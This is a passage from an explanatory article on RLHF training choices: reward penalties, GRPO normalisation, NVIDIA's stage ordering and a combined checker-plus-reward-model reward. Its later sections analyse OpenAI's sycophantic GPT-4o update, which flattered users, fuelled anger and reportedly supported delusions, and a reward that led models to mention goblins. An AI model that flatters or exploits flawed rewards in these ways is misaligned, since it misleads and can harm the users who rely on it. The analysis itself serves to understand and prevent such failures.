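The penalty applies only when the raw score is positive, which is odd because the score has no meaningful zero. Suppose the answers to one prompt score between 2 and 5, and the answers to another score between −5 and −2. The differences in quality could be the same, but the policy would lose reward for long answers only on the first prompt. The final run used the penalty throughout, so we can't tell from its results how much the penalty contributed.

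Chang and colleagues released the checkpoint from iteration 29. In their description of the stage, they give no rule for choosing it. Every five steps, they measured the policy's average score on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests and creative writing. This could show whether the rise in score carried over to new prompts, but not whether the answers were getting better, because they used the same Skywork model for scoring as in training.

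For the final results on Arena-Hard v2, a different AI judge compared the policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. The policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. These are large gains for a short training stage, but the official release of the same base model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. The results may be slightly too favourable if the Arena-Hard curve influenced the choice of checkpoint.

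No score moved by more than 1.3 points on the benchmarks that the team monitored during the RLHF stage. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.75% on the 2024 AIME and did not change on the 2025 AIME. The paper's wider results include a larger drop, from 54.0 to 51.4, on Seal-0, a set of questions for which web searches return conflicting information. One run is not enough to tell whether RLHF or chance caused this drop.

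The team's search stage also offers some evidence on whether GRPO should divide by the spread of noisy scores. When only one of 16 answers succeeds, dividing gives it an advantage of +3.75 whether it beats the others by a full point or by 0.1, so Chang and colleagues left the division out. In a paired test, the run without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation, with results from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 for the run with it.

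### NVIDIA puts RLHF first

Wang and colleagues chose the opposite order because they wanted RLHF to make the policy more concise before it learned to solve harder problems. Their policy writes out its reasoning before its answer, and the reward model normally scores only the answer. If the reasoning has not finished after 12,000 tokens, the reward model scores the whole unfinished text instead, and the score is usually low. The policy therefore learns to stop repeating itself and finish its reasoning.

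The table follows the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model that can answer with or without written reasoning. Each column shows its scores after one stage.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | RLHF | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
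| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 26.1 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 30.6 | 31.6 | 37.2 |

RLHF accounts for 10.5 of the 14.4 points that the policy gained on LiveCodeBench, even though the team had removed competitive programming from the RLHF prompts. The policy also used far fewer tokens to reason about these problems, so some of the gain probably came from finishing solutions that would otherwise have exceeded the limit of 64,000 tokens per answer.

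Most of the improvement in chat remained after four further stages of training. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because later rewards rarely conflicted with the earlier ones, and because in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing its old behaviour unless the new reward discourages it.

In an early version of the recipe, the team trained on mathematics and coding before running RLHF. They found that starting mathematics training from a policy that had already been through RLHF gave better initial accuracy and needed fewer steps. But the table includes results for only one order, so we can't tell from it how much the final result depends on the order.

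The two companies' choices may conflict less than they seem to. NVIDIA trained against its reward model for about 800 steps with no KL penalty, but it had several later stages in which to repair any damage. Amazon had no later stage, which is a reason to keep RLHF short. NVIDIA's approach also relied on a large reward model. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the team had to stop after only 350 steps to avoid a collapse. Bounding the reward and changing how the loss was averaged extended this to 950 steps.

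### Combining a reward model with a checker

RLHF lowered the policy's score on IFEval, which tests exact instructions such as word limits, from 70.8 to 50.1. Wang and colleagues think the reward model favoured qualities that people like in general, even when those qualities conflicted with the instruction. The next stage, which used a program to check whether responses followed the instructions, raised the score to 90.4.

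That program had the opposite weakness. It would give full reward to a badly written summary as long as the summary stayed within the word limit. In early experiments, training on its reward alone undid some of the improvement in chat. For their models that always write out their reasoning, Wang and colleagues therefore combined the program with the reward model:

- if the answer breaks an instruction, the reward is 0
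- if it follows every instruction, the reward is 1 + σ(s).

Here s is the reward model's score, normalised within the group of answers as in GRPO. An answer that follows the instructions gets a reward of 1.73 if s is 1 and 1.27 if s is −1. A high score from the reward model can't make up for failing to follow the instructions. With this reward, the 14-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 56.2 to 81.3, while its ArenaHard score fell only from 93.1 to 90.2.

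A rule like this needs a condition that a program can check. No simple program can detect whether an answer is flattering or agrees too readily, so developers have to weigh learned signals against one another. OpenAI got this balance wrong in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model had supported delusions.

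According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written principles, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse.

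Adding a new reward signal can change a policy even when the old signal stays the same. As an invented example, suppose the total reward is (1 − w) times the main signal plus w times the thumbs signal.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with w = 0.3 | Total with w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

If the starting policy writes both answers equally often and the KL coefficient β is 0.05, the ideal policy gives the honest answer 11 times as often as the flattering one when w is 0.3. When w is 0.4, it gives the flattering answer about twice as often as the honest one. The main signal still ranks the two answers correctly, so a test of its accuracy would miss this shift. Developers need to test the combined reward and the policy trained on it.

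Like β, the weights are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, so adding a signal can change the balance by more than you would expect from its weight.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made them part of the release process.

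OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how people use the product. Some of this is the same kind of evidence that had gone into the new reward. If users give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them, flattery will raise ratings both in training and in the test. The A/B test was therefore a weak check for this error, just as a gold reward model is a weak check on a proxy that has the same errors.

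OpenAI's expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable test results over these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The problem was clear by Sunday, 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

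OpenAI then promised several changes to how it releases models:

- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good
- to add tests for sycophancy
- to give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model
- to let some volunteers test certain versions early
- to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

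The first of these changes matters most, because OpenAI had given the testers' doubts less weight than the numbers. The posts describe what OpenAI intended to do but can't show how well the changes worked.

### How far one company's account can go

The explanation is plausible because it fits laboratory evidence that annotators and reward models sometimes favour agreement over accuracy. But OpenAI calls it an "early assessment", and its two posts don't include the reward weights, the amount of thumbs data or the size of the change in sycophancy. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the primary signal came from a reward model trained on preference pairs.

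The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of the same model trained with and without the thumbs signal, with everything else unchanged. Without it, outsiders can't separate the effect of that signal from the effects of the new data, the changes to memory, or the way these interacted. OpenAI said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence that it does so in general.

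The two posts also differ slightly. The earlier one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The later one says the reward based on them was new. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another way, but the company does not explain this. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, was interested to learn that the reward was new. He considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

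### A reward that favoured goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) gives more evidence about a later, less harmful case. It explains why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers.

"Nerdy" was one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's playful instructions explain part of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

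OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning, which could teach the model to mention the creatures again even after the original reward was gone.

This account is stronger than the one about sycophancy because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and tracked the habit during training. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on human preferences, so the account is evidence about what models learn from a flawed reward, not about preference data in particular. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's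 coding tool, it mentioned goblins again, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress this.
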